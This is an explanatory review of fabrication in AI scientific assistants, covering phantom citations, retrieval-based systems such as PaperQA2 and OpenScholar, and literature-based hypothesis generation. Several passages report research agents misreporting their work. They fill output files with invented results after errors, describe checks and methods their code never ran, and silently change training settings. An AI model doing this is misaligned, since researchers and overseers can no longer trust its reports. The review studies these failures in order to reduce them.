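# Hallucination control in AI scientific assistants: internal review and restriction to established knowledge

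## What fabrication means in a research assistant

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict text. It produces fluent prose on almost any scientific subject, whether or not the prose is true. An agent is an LLM with a role, instructions and usually tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. It works over several steps instead of giving a single reply. An AI research assistant is one or more LLMs or agents doing part of a scientific project. Fabrication, which most of the literature calls hallucination, means presenting something as a fact, source or result when nothing in the evidence supports it.

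Research assistants usually search the literature, propose a hypothesis, run an experiment or analysis, and write the paper, but they differ widely in how much of this they do. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, a survey by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), distinguishes systems that carry out set stages of a project under human direction from systems meant to run the whole cycle. Coscientist, built on GPT-4, designed and ran a palladium-catalysed reaction in a physical laboratory. The AI Scientist goes from an idea in machine learning to code to a drafted paper.

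A research assistant can fabricate at every stage of its work. In a literature search, it can return a publication that does not exist, or a finding that a real publication does not contain. It can propose a hypothesis based on a mechanism that contradicts known biology, or claim without support that the hypothesis is new. It can report numbers that no experimental run produced, and write a paper describing a procedure that nobody carried out. Errors can also carry over from one stage to the next. A non-existent study from the literature search can become the premise of the hypothesis, then the reason for the experiment, and finally one of fifty entries in the reference list, where it looks like background.

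### The kinds of fabrication

A phantom reference is a citation to a publication that does not exist. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a large study of invented citations, gives an example from a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the Journal of Software Engineering. No major bibliographic database lists this article. References follow a rigid template, so a model trained on huge numbers of them can fill in likely author names, a title and a journal even when no such paper exists.

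*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classed 66 of 100 hallucinated citations in NeurIPS 2025 papers as entirely invented and the other 34 as other kinds of failure. Some references are only partly invented. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that gave the exact title of a real study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the database number of a paper on orthodontics. More often, the models they tested named the right first author and made up the co-authors. Readers can still find a paper cited this way, so the reference is faulty, but the paper exists. Published fabrication rates depend on whether a study counts faulty references, references to nonexistent papers, or both.

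A real reference that does not support the claim is harder to catch than a phantom one, because a reader who looks it up will find it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* (2026) reports an extreme case, a retracted study of China's space industry whose citations included a Chinese government policy document on eye health. A more ordinary case is a mouse study cited for a claim about patients. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider such mismatched references more prevalent than phantom ones, although their study does not measure them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics and research integrity at Northwestern University, takes a similar view of inaccurate and biased citations in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

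An invented result is a number, table or figure that no experiment or computation produced. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce published physics papers, includes a task built on the density-matrix renormalization group, a numerical method for quantum systems of many particles that refines its answer by sweeping repeatedly through the system. One agent's code had all the right components, but its sweeps only repeated the warm-up step, and its plotting scripts ignored the simulation and drew curves from a decay formula with the constants typed in. *PRBench* describes a regular pattern in which the agent writes plausible code, hits an error or a bottleneck, and then fills the output files by some shortcut. The files pass a superficial check because they have the correct format. Such failures appear to be common. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that the benchmark MLR-Bench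 found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected.

Sometimes the code ran and the numbers are genuine, but the method description does not match the code. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports one such paper, written by its own system. The text described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by an LLM, but the submitted code was a fixed routing rule that never called an LLM. *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which agents cut the number of passes over the training data to fit the available computing power and did not report the change. The description can also include work that never happened. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent comparing two historical texts claimed to have cross-checked its coding against a catalogue of 30 passages from one and 14 from the other. Its code contained no catalogue,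 only about twenty scores that the agent itself had assigned. An LLM grader that did not check the report against the code gave it full marks on every dimension.

A false claim of novelty asserts that an idea is new when someone has already published it. For example, an assistant might propose training a neural network on small batches of data instead of the full set at every step, and call the method new, though textbooks have taught it for decades. A novelty claim covers the entire literature, but the evidence for it is usually one search that found nothing. Wei and colleagues write that the multi-agent system Robin proposed the drug ripasudil for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, and that nobody had previously linked the two. The reliability of that second claim depends on how thoroughly the literature was searched.

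An implausible mechanism is a causal explanation that contradicts what is known or skips a step for which there is no evidence. For example, an assistant might attribute a drug's effect on mature human red blood cells to a change in gene transcription, even though those cells have no nucleus and transcribe no genes. *Beyond fabrication* cites a 2026 study in which research agents defended mechanisms that their own results contradicted.

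A system can do well on one kind of fabrication and badly on another. In *ScientistOne*'s comparison, version 2 of the AI Scientist had no phantom references among 159, because it fetches references from a database before it writes. It scored low on the match between method and code, though part of that score reflects extra tuning code in the files it submits. A buyer or reviewer can therefore learn very little from a single "hallucination rate".

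### Why a hypothesis is not a fabrication

Definitions of hallucination made for chatbots fit scientific work poorly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a common scheme that divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the output contradicts or invents facts, and failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the material or instructions supplied. A new hypothesis about a drug has no established fact to match and no source that states it, so a detector built strictly on this scheme could flag every original idea an assistant produced.

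A research assistant fabricates when it presents a statement as having support that does not exist. When it offers a hypothesis, it marks the statement as unproven and proposes it for testing, so the lack of proof misleads nobody. Many honest hypotheses turn out false, and a fabricated claim can turn out true by luck, so whether a statement is true does not determine which of the two it is.

After proposing the drug ripasudil, Robin analysed gene-expression data and found increased expression of ABCA1, a gene that regulates the movement of lipids out of cells. Wei and colleagues report this as a "potential mechanism of action". An assistant might write, "Treated cells showed higher ABCA1 expression", which reports a result that can be checked against the data. It might instead write, "Ripasudil may protect the retina by raising ABCA1". This is a hypothesis that the expression data give a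 reason to test, and "may" signals that it hasn't been tested yet. "Ripasudil protects the retina by raising ABCA1" asserts a known cause, but an increase that accompanies treatment does not show that the increase protects the retina. Testing that would require blocking ABCA1 and seeing whether the benefit disappears.

The flat version is a fabrication rather than just an overstatement, because it presents the mechanism as a finding without evidence that it is one. The existing evidence supports only the observation and makes the mechanism worth investigating. The sentence would still be a fabrication if a later experiment proved it right. Adding a citation to a real paper on ABCA1 and lipids would make it worse, because the paper would not support the claim.

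An assistant may hedge a mechanism in a paper's discussion and drop the hedge in the abstract, so a checker has to look at every place where the claim appears. A hedge may also cover only part of a sentence. In "because ripasudil is known to clear lipids from the retina, it may slow the disease", only the second half is a hypothesis. The first half is stated as fact and needs a source. If that source doesn't exist, the hypothesis contains a fabrication even though it is properly labelled. A workable rule is to require support for the premises and a label marking the conclusion as a hypothesis. Under this rule, an implausible mechanism marked as a guess is a bad hypothesis, but it becomes a fabrication if the assistant presents it as established.

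*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) uses a broader term, "claim drift", for an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and its sources, code or experiments. Its measure counts both confirmed mismatches and claims that nobody can verify from the records. That is sensible for an audit, but a claim may be unverifiable only because a log file is missing, so the rate of claim drift does not show how often an assistant invents claims.

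### How common phantom references are

Phantom references are the best-measured kind of fabrication because a cited title either exists or it doesn't. Researchers have measured them by searching for them in published papers and by asking models directly for references.

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest check for invented references, covering 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles. They looked for each title in two large indexes, used an LLM to discard non-academic items and repair garbled titles, and then searched Google Scholar for the rest. Because some genuine references fail any such search, they took the failure rate from before LLMs were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucination. By August 2025 the excess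 was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

This design estimates a total but cannot identify which references are invented. It also cannot rule out causes other than LLMs for the rise in the failure rate. However, arXiv subfields with more signs of LLM-assisted writing had higher failure rates (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more such signs. Most affected papers contained only a modest share of bad references, so a few careless authors cannot account for the rise. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations on arXiv passed its moderation, and 85.3% of the non-existent citations found in bioRxiv preprints remained in the published articles.

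In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) looked for individual fabricated references in biomedical papers. They found 4,046 in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

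Both studies show the rise steepening in mid-2024, but their totals differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years of much the same literature. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. The *Lancet* team flagged non-existent titles whose identifiers led to unrelated papers, so it would have missed invented references with no working identifier. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the team could verify 97.1 million of the audit's roughly 125.6 million references. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, and the real number in biomedicine is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

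The problem extends well beyond medicine. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports that the same Columbia University group audited 500,000 science and engineering papers and found one affected paper in 435 in early 2026. The rate was highest in physics and lowest in chemistry. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at a single 2025 meeting.

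Not every bad reference comes from a model, though. When Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from AI and computer-security conferences, their software flagged 2,530 references, and human reviewers cleared 1,301 as valid. Some of the 739 that were invalid predate ChatGPT. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers and probably came from the "cite" button on a conference website.

Xu and colleagues measured how often 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 invent references. They asked each model for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 subfields of computer science and obtained 331,809 usable references. They counted a reference as invented if they found no title more than 90% similar to it in the databases or on the web. By this test, 50.3% were invented, and a manual check of 400 of these confirmed 98%. Averaged over the models, the rate ranged from 28.8% in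 computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. The study covered only computer science, so it doesn't directly measure the rate in chemistry or medicine. Rates for single models varied as much across subfields. DeepSeek invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in the leftover category of "other" computer science.

| Model | Invented references, all runs (%) | Search and step-by-step reasoning off (%) | Both on (%) |
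|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 42.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 68.1 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 94.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
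| Phi-4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9 | 95.3 | 94.6 |

Online search appears to have made no difference on average (52.7% invented with it off, 54.8% with it on), but the comparison is weak evidence about retrieval in either direction. Xu and colleagues switched search on through a third-party service, and they caution that the setting may not have activated the vendors' own search tools.

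The prompt also matters because it required an exact number of "realistic and credible references" and prohibited apologies and empty lists. A model that could recall only four relevant papers was not allowed to stop there. These rates show what models produce when they must fill a list, and Xu and colleagues call them a controlled baseline, not an estimate of real-world prevalence.

In Xu and colleagues' data, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invented, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Recent work is what a literature search most needs to find, and models have memorized the least of it. The study also measured stability over repeated runs, defined as one minus the ratio of distinct titles to total references. DeepSeek's valid references scored 0.58 and its invented ones 0.23. Famous papers recur, while invented ones mostly change from run to run. Asking a model to check references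 helped little. Given 100 entries, half of them valid, the 13 models judged 38% correctly on average, which is worse than chance.

Newer models invent references less often than older ones, but still do so frequently. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models, released up to May 2026 and without web search, 69 biomedical passages with one reference missing. The models invented a reference in 55.4% of cases overall, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests and invented a reference in 21.3% of those it answered. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was already a fabrication in the published paper, which may make the test harder than an everyday request.

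Rates this high are far above the fractions of a percent found in most of the published literature, probably because authors still find most of their references by other means and remove many of the bad ones. An assistant that writes a paper with nobody checking has neither safeguard unless its designers build one in.

### Where controls can act

Designers can restrict the assistant's inputs so that it answers only from retrieved papers or a chosen collection. This is meant to prevent invented references, but a model can still misread a real paper. Designers can also restrict inference by limiting how far a hypothesis may go beyond established findings, mainly to prevent implausible mechanisms.

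Critic agents, which look for faults in another agent's work, can also review the output. ResearchAgent, for example, uses a panel of reviewing agents to improve research ideas. An "internal review board" in this sense is such a panel of software. It is unrelated to the institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves research on people, and cannot replace it. Xu and colleagues, for example, needed that committee's approval before they surveyed 97 researchers about their citation habits.

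Claim verification compares each sentence with the source, log or code behind it, so it can detect invented results and misdescribed methods. An assistant can also decline to answer or say that the evidence is insufficient, though the usual training of LLMs discourages this by giving credit for lucky guesses but not for blank answers.

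## Answering only from retrieved literature

A model that reconstructs references from memory produces many that match no real paper. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model real references to copy. Software searches a collection of papers and puts the relevant passages into the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages and cites them by label, so every reference comes from a database record.

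PaperQA2 and OpenScholar are useful examples because their developers published both the designs and the test results. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox et al., 2024) describes PaperQA2, from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) describes the system of the same name, from a team led by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

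### From question to cited answer

A researcher's question usually makes a poor search string, so the system rewrites it. PaperQA2's agent turns the question into keywords and tries others if too few relevant papers come back. Skarlinski and colleagues found that a version that followed a fixed sequence of searching, gathering evidence and answering was significantly less accurate. They attributed the difference to the agent's ability to go back and search again. OpenScholar compares the question directly with its own collection, sends keywords to the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and runs a web search limited to academic sites.

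OpenScholar's collection holds 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million blocks of about 250 words. A model converts each block into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system converts the question into a vector too and retrieves the 100 closest blocks. PaperQA2 searches for whole papers first, then splits them into blocks. It can also follow citations, adding papers that cite a relevant paper or appear in its reference list.

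Comparing vectors is fast but crude, because the system computes each passage's vector before it receives the question. OpenScholar therefore passes the candidate passages to a second model, which processes the question and each passage together and scores how well they match. OpenScholar keeps at most three passages from any one paper and gives extra weight to highly cited papers. When a question needs several papers, it sends the ten best passages to the writing model.

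PaperQA2 adds a step before writing the answer, in which an LLM reads up to 30 of the best passages, summarises what each contributes to the question, and scores its relevance. If a passage compares five drugs and the question concerns one of them, the summary can leave out the other four. Accuracy fell significantly when Skarlinski and colleagues removed this step. But when a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the summaries, accuracy was lower than with no summaries. The step can also lose important qualifications, because the writing model works from the summaries rather than the passages.

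The model then writes the answer and attaches citations. OpenScholar produces a draft and up to three comments on it, for example that it covers only one type of experiment. It searches again where a comment points to a gap, and revises the draft. Finally, the same model checks that each statement needing a citation has one, and uses the passages already retrieved to add any that are missing. In this last step, the model looks for a supporting passage after it has written the sentence. If the passage fits only loosely, the answer cites a real paper for a claim that the paper does not make.

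If the search finds nothing useful, the system should decline to answer. PaperQA2 can reply that it has insufficient information, and Skarlinski and colleagues tested this on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 declined 21.9% of the questions and got 66.0% right, which leaves about 12% wrong. Biologists who had a doctorate or were working towards one got a similar share right, 67.7%, with about a week and any online tools they liked. Counting only the questions each answered, PaperQA2 was correct on 85.2% and the biologists on 73.8%.

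### Measuring whether the citations hold

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing support that have it. The example answer below, about an imaginary drug, shows how to compute both.

| Sentence | Needs support | Citations | Content of the cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The drug lowered blood pressure in adults. | Yes | A, B | Both report this |
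| 2. The effect lasted six months. | Yes | C | C reports this |
| 3. It worked equally well in children. | Yes | D | D studied only adults |
| 4. One patient in ten developed a cough. | Yes | None | |
| 5. Doctors would need to weigh these points. | No | None | |

Three of the four citations support their sentences, so precision is 75%. Two of the four sentences that need support have it, so recall is 50%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 60%. Asai and colleagues apply a stricter test of precision that also requires each citation to be necessary, so unnecessary citations can lower the score.

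Neither measure tests whether an answer is true or complete. Sentence 1 counts as supported even if paper A is wrong. An answer containing only sentence 2 would score 100% on both measures but leave out most of what the reader needs.

Asai and colleagues computed citation F1 on questions that require several papers to answer:

| System | Computer science | Mixed fields | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
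|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o given retrieved passages | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations. Putting retrieved passages in the prompt accounts for much of the improvement, and OpenScholar's feedback and checking steps add more. But the highest score in the table is 63.1, so even the best system often left a sentence without proper support or attached a citation that failed the test. OpenScholar appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Nature Asia's press release, *Computer science* (2026), describes its citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts, which would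 mean that experts' own citations also fail this test fairly often.

According to the *Nature* release, OpenScholar also beat GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5% in correctness. Those margins match the percentage-point differences in the preprint for the small model on 100 computer-science questions. An LLM marked those answers, mostly against experts' lists of key points. PaperQA2 was at some disadvantage because Asai and colleagues ran it without access to paywalled papers. It still matched or beat OpenScholar's small model on citations in three of the four subject groups, but it cost 30 cents to $2.30 a question, compared with about a third of a cent for the small model. In a separate comparison, 16 scientists preferred the small model's answers to expert-written ones 51% of the time, and those from OpenScholar's GPT-4o version 70% of the time.

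Both groups have since released newer tools. Ai2 now offers report writing in a product called Asta and, according to its *Now in Nature* (2026), is extending the approach to multi-step searches with a system called DR Tulu. In *Introducing PaperQA3*, White, Braza and colleagues (2026) announced PaperQA3, which reads figures and tables as well as text. They asked it how much accuracy AlphaFold2, the protein-structure program, lost when its developers removed one component. The answer appears only in a figure, so PaperQA2 could not have found it.

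White and colleagues report that PaperQA3 improves accuracy by 15% to 45% over PaperQA2 on parts of LABBench2, a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiple-choice questions of LitQA2 with open ones, so a system can no longer pick a likely option from a list. Edison Scientific built both PaperQA3 and the benchmark, so an outside replication would be useful. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't measure how often PaperQA3's citations fail to support its sentences.

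### Retrieval inside Robin

Robin, another FutureHouse system, uses retrieval to decide which experiments to propose. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Robin*, a preprint of the paper that *Nature* published in May 2026. Two of Robin's agents, Crow and Falcon, build on PaperQA2. Crow writes short literature summaries and Falcon writes long ones. A third agent, Finch, analyses experimental data by writing and running code.

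Robin starts with only the name of a disease. For dry age-related macular degeneration, it wrote general questions for Crow and used the answers to list ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. Crow then reported on a laboratory test for each mechanism, and an LLM ranked the reports by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked idea was to improve phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf debris, in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina. After a further review of about 400 papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon described the case for each drug and its limitations, and a second round of comparisons ranked them. Human researchers chose from the top-ranked drugs and did the laboratory work.

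One of the first drugs they tested, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis in cultured cells. Robin then suggested measuring gene expression in cells treated with Y-27632, and Finch found a threefold rise in ABCA1. The survey by Wei and colleagues attributes this finding to ripasudil, which Robin proposed in a later round. The two drugs inhibit the same enzyme, so ripasudil may well have the same effect on ABCA1, but that is an inference from the Y-27632 result.

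Ripasudil raised phagocytosis more than Y-27632 did. Finch's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found that the drug worked in cell culture, but a fourfold disagreement about the size of the effect is serious, and literature retrieval would not have prevented it. In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report further validation in primary human stem cells from the same retinal layer. Nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps patients with the disease, and Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to the *Nature* press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

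Robin's hypothesis started from a published finding that its literature agents retrieved. When Ghareeb and colleagues traced the choice of Y-27632, they found that Crow's search had included a single paper in which the compound improved phagocytosis in poorly performing cells from human donors. Robin's own contribution was to apply that finding to dry macular degeneration. One paper is enough to justify an experiment, but it would be weak support for a claim of fact.

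Robin's developers also ran an ablation, testing the system without its Crow and Falcon agents. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* reports that the number of invented citations rose dramatically, but gives no figures. The increase is consistent with GPT-4o's results with and without retrieval, and with those of ScientistOne, which retrieves every reference and had no invented ones among 337. Because removing both agents removes searching, ranking and summarising together, the ablation does not show which of these steps matters most.

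### Choosing the permitted documents

A rule that an assistant may answer only from the literature must specify which literature. The strictest common choice is to allow only peer-reviewed papers, which at least one expert has usually read critically. This excludes preprints, where much new work in physics and computer science first appears, so the assistant could easily call an idea new months after someone posted it. Peer review is also poor at catching some faults, including the non-existent citations that Zhao and colleagues traced from bioRxiv preprints into the published articles.

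PaperQA3 is less strict about source quality. It provides information about each source, such as whether the journal is predatory (one that charges authors and does little real reviewing), for the model to use when weighing the evidence. White and colleagues say this counters the tendency of LLMs to treat every source as reliable. PaperQA3 keeps preprints and labels them, but the protection then depends on whether the model takes the label into account.

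Anyone can inspect an open-access corpus such as OpenScholar's. Ai2 released the index and the code, so an outsider can rerun a search and see what the system had available. However, the corpus includes papers based on their copyright terms rather than their quality or relevance. OpenScholar can add paywalled papers found through its other searches, but only their abstracts, which would not be enough to answer questions like those in LitQA2.

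The user can also choose the documents. PaperQA2's public code works on PDF files that the user has downloaded, which may include articles from subscription journals and unpublished reports. This suits a narrow task, such as comparing the dosing rules in 30 trial protocols. However, the user may leave out papers that disagree, perhaps without knowing they exist, and the answer will look just as well supported. A collection of 30 files is also too small to show whether an idea is new.

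An assistant can sensibly restrict the sources it cites for facts but search as widely as possible, including preprints and patents, before it calls an idea new. Critic agents need the same wide search to check claims of novelty. A narrow corpus may also make the assistant's hypotheses less original.

### Faults that retrieval leaves in place

Retrieval makes invented citations much less likely, but a real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Skarlinski and colleagues measured this with WikiCrow, a version of PaperQA2 that writes encyclopaedia articles about human genes. Experts graded statements from WikiCrow and Wikipedia without knowing which was which. Citations failed to support 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Of WikiCrow's 23 failures, 12 were errors of reasoning, such as claiming more than a finding supports, and 10 were attribution problems,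 where the right source was usually cited elsewhere in the article. At a similar rate, a review with 200 cited claims would still contain more than 25 that their citations do not support.

The main remedy is to compare each finished sentence with the original passage, since the summary may have left out a limitation. PaperQA3 shows the page or figure behind a citation, which makes this quicker for a human reader, but a person or a separate checking program must still do the comparison.

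A claim from a retracted paper can pass that comparison, because the paper does contain it. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on publication bias in AI research systems, cites two studies of how chatbots handle such papers. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the problem. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

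This fault is fairly easy to fix. Databases such as Retraction Watch and Crossref list retractions, and software can check every retrieved paper against them, as PaperQA3 does with its own metadata. Chauhan also proposes a score for comparing systems, defined as one minus the share of supporting citations that rely on retracted work without a warning. A report with one such citation among 40 scores 0.975, which looks excellent even if the whole conclusion depends on the retracted paper. The score is therefore better for comparing systems on disputed topics than for approving a single report.

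Retraction lists do not help with studies that fail to replicate, because journals rarely retract a paper for that reason alone. Chauhan cites an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research, in which only 11 held up. An assistant can only judge such a study itself. Laurent and colleagues built a test of this judgement from 100 systematic reviews. Each of its 150 questions names a study that experts excluded and asks why. The test is a useful start, but its questions reveal that something is wrong with the study, which the model would have to detect for itself in ordinary use.

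Negative results are harder to deal with, because many of them never enter the literature. Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as

Δ = P(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − P(the hypothesis is true or replicates),

with both probabilities taken over hypotheses in the published record. In psychology, if papers present about 92% of hypotheses as successful and about 36% replicate, the gap is 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Some failed replications are themselves mistaken, so these figures probably overstate how much of the literature is false.

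Chauhan uses ego depletion, the theory that using self-control drains a limited mental resource, as an example of the problem. Many early studies supported the theory, but a large 2016 replication across several laboratories found little sign of the effect. An assistant that retrieves only the early papers could propose a well-cited programme of ego-depletion treatments without inventing anything. OpenScholar's preference for highly cited papers could make this worse, because an early positive finding has had longer to collect citations than the study that contradicted it.

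Chauhan argues that a research system also amplifies the bias, by a factor of 2.18. This is the product of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated evaluation. The factors draw on real findings, such as one that LLM summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of cases, but Chauhan chose the values and did not measure them in a working system. Chauhan also defines every factor as at least one, so the product could never show a reduction, even for a system that deliberately looked for contrary evidence. The 2.18 is therefore an illustration, though the size of the gap in the literature has reasonable support.

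One remedy is a database of failed experiments that software can search, listing the hypothesis, method, outcome and effect size of each. It depends on scientists recording their failures, and in one study that Chauhan cites, they were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. Chauhan also wants developers to publish a "training corpus card" stating what share of a system's sources are negative results and whether the system filters out retracted papers. The card would at least let readers see how underrepresented negative results are.

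Searching for disagreement in the literature is more practical for now. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 extract claims from 93 biology papers and look for published findings that contradicted them. It found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them. An assistant could check each premise of a hypothesis the same way before relying on it. In the ego-depletion case, this search should find the 2016 replication, but it cannot find unpublished experiments.

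Paywalls hide published work. An assistant without a subscription may miss an earlier paper that already proposed its idea, or see only the abstract, which tends to omit negative findings. Access through a university library solves much of this where the licence permits automated reading, and users can add PDFs they already have. If neither is possible, the system should mark which sources it read only as abstracts and list the relevant papers it could not open, so that a person with access can read them before anyone claims the idea is new.

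## Limiting inference beyond established findings

Retrieval gives an assistant real papers to cite, but a new hypothesis must go beyond them. The assistant may then make a reasoning leap, a step to a conclusion that no source states and no intermediate step supports. One way to limit leaps is to build the argument only from established knowledge, meaning findings that the system may treat as given, so that only their combination is new. The information scientist Don Swanson worked this way in the 1980s.

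### Swanson's fish oil hypothesis

In 1986 Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels overreact to cold and cut off blood to the fingers and toes. He inferred this from two groups of papers, without running an experiment. The papers' results fitted together, but their authors were unaware of each other. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of his work, reports that he called what such papers jointly contain "undiscovered public knowledge".

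The method links a concept A to a concept C through a shared concept B. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a search tool built on the same idea, explains how dietary fish oil (A) was linked to Raynaud's (C) through properties of the blood (B). A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. Other papers, which did not mention Raynaud's, showed that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelet clumping tends to be high in Raynaud's patients and that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces it. Fish oil therefore changed several features of the blood in the direction that Raynaud's patients seemed to need, and nobody had published on the two together.

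Fish oil's effect on the blood is a causal finding, but the link between viscous blood and Raynaud's is only an association. If the viscosity is a by-product of the disease, fish oil could thin the blood without affecting the attacks. These findings therefore justify only a test of fish oil in patients. *EpiphaNet* describes the connection as therapeutically useful, but the two sets of papers could not have established that by themselves.

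*MKEM*, a later text-mining paper, points out that the inference depends largely on the form of the statements, since "A causes B" and "B causes C" can be joined whatever A, B and C mean. This makes the method easy to automate but also produces far too many hypotheses. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* repeated the Raynaud's search on medical records from before 1986 and found 1,852 linking terms, of which it counted 148 as useful. Fish oil came 141st among the suggested targets. Filtering the linking terms down to 47 raised it to 80th, or to 45th under a different ranking rule. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, fish oil came 1,025th when the software counted shared relationships and 1,512th when it used a statistical measure of association, so a laboratory working down either list would have tested over a thousand other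 ideas first.

### Hypotheses built along a graph

A knowledge graph stores findings as a network in which each node is a concept, such as a gene or a material, and each edge is a relation between two concepts. Swanson's argument is a path of two edges. An LLM can follow longer paths and write a full proposal from what it finds along them.

Ghafarollahi and Buehler (2024), in *SciAgents*, built such a system for materials inspired by biology. According to MIT's *Need a research hypothesis?* (2024), they used a generative model to turn about 1,000 papers into a graph. The user names two concepts, or the software picks them at random, and the system extracts the part of the graph that connects them. One agent, the Ontologist, defines the terms and explains the relations between them. A second writes a research proposal with a guess at the mechanism, a third adds experiments and simulations,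 and a critic lists weaknesses. Further agents search the literature to judge whether the idea is new.

Given "silk" and "energy intensive", SciAgents proposed combining silk with dandelion pigments and predicted that the material would be much stronger than ordinary silk products and take less energy to process. The path explains why silk, pigment and energy use appear in the same proposal, but the prediction about strength came from the LLM. Its edges may also contain mistakes, since a model extracted them. Ghafarollahi and Buehler offered the proposals as ideas to pursue, and nobody had made the silk material when they published.

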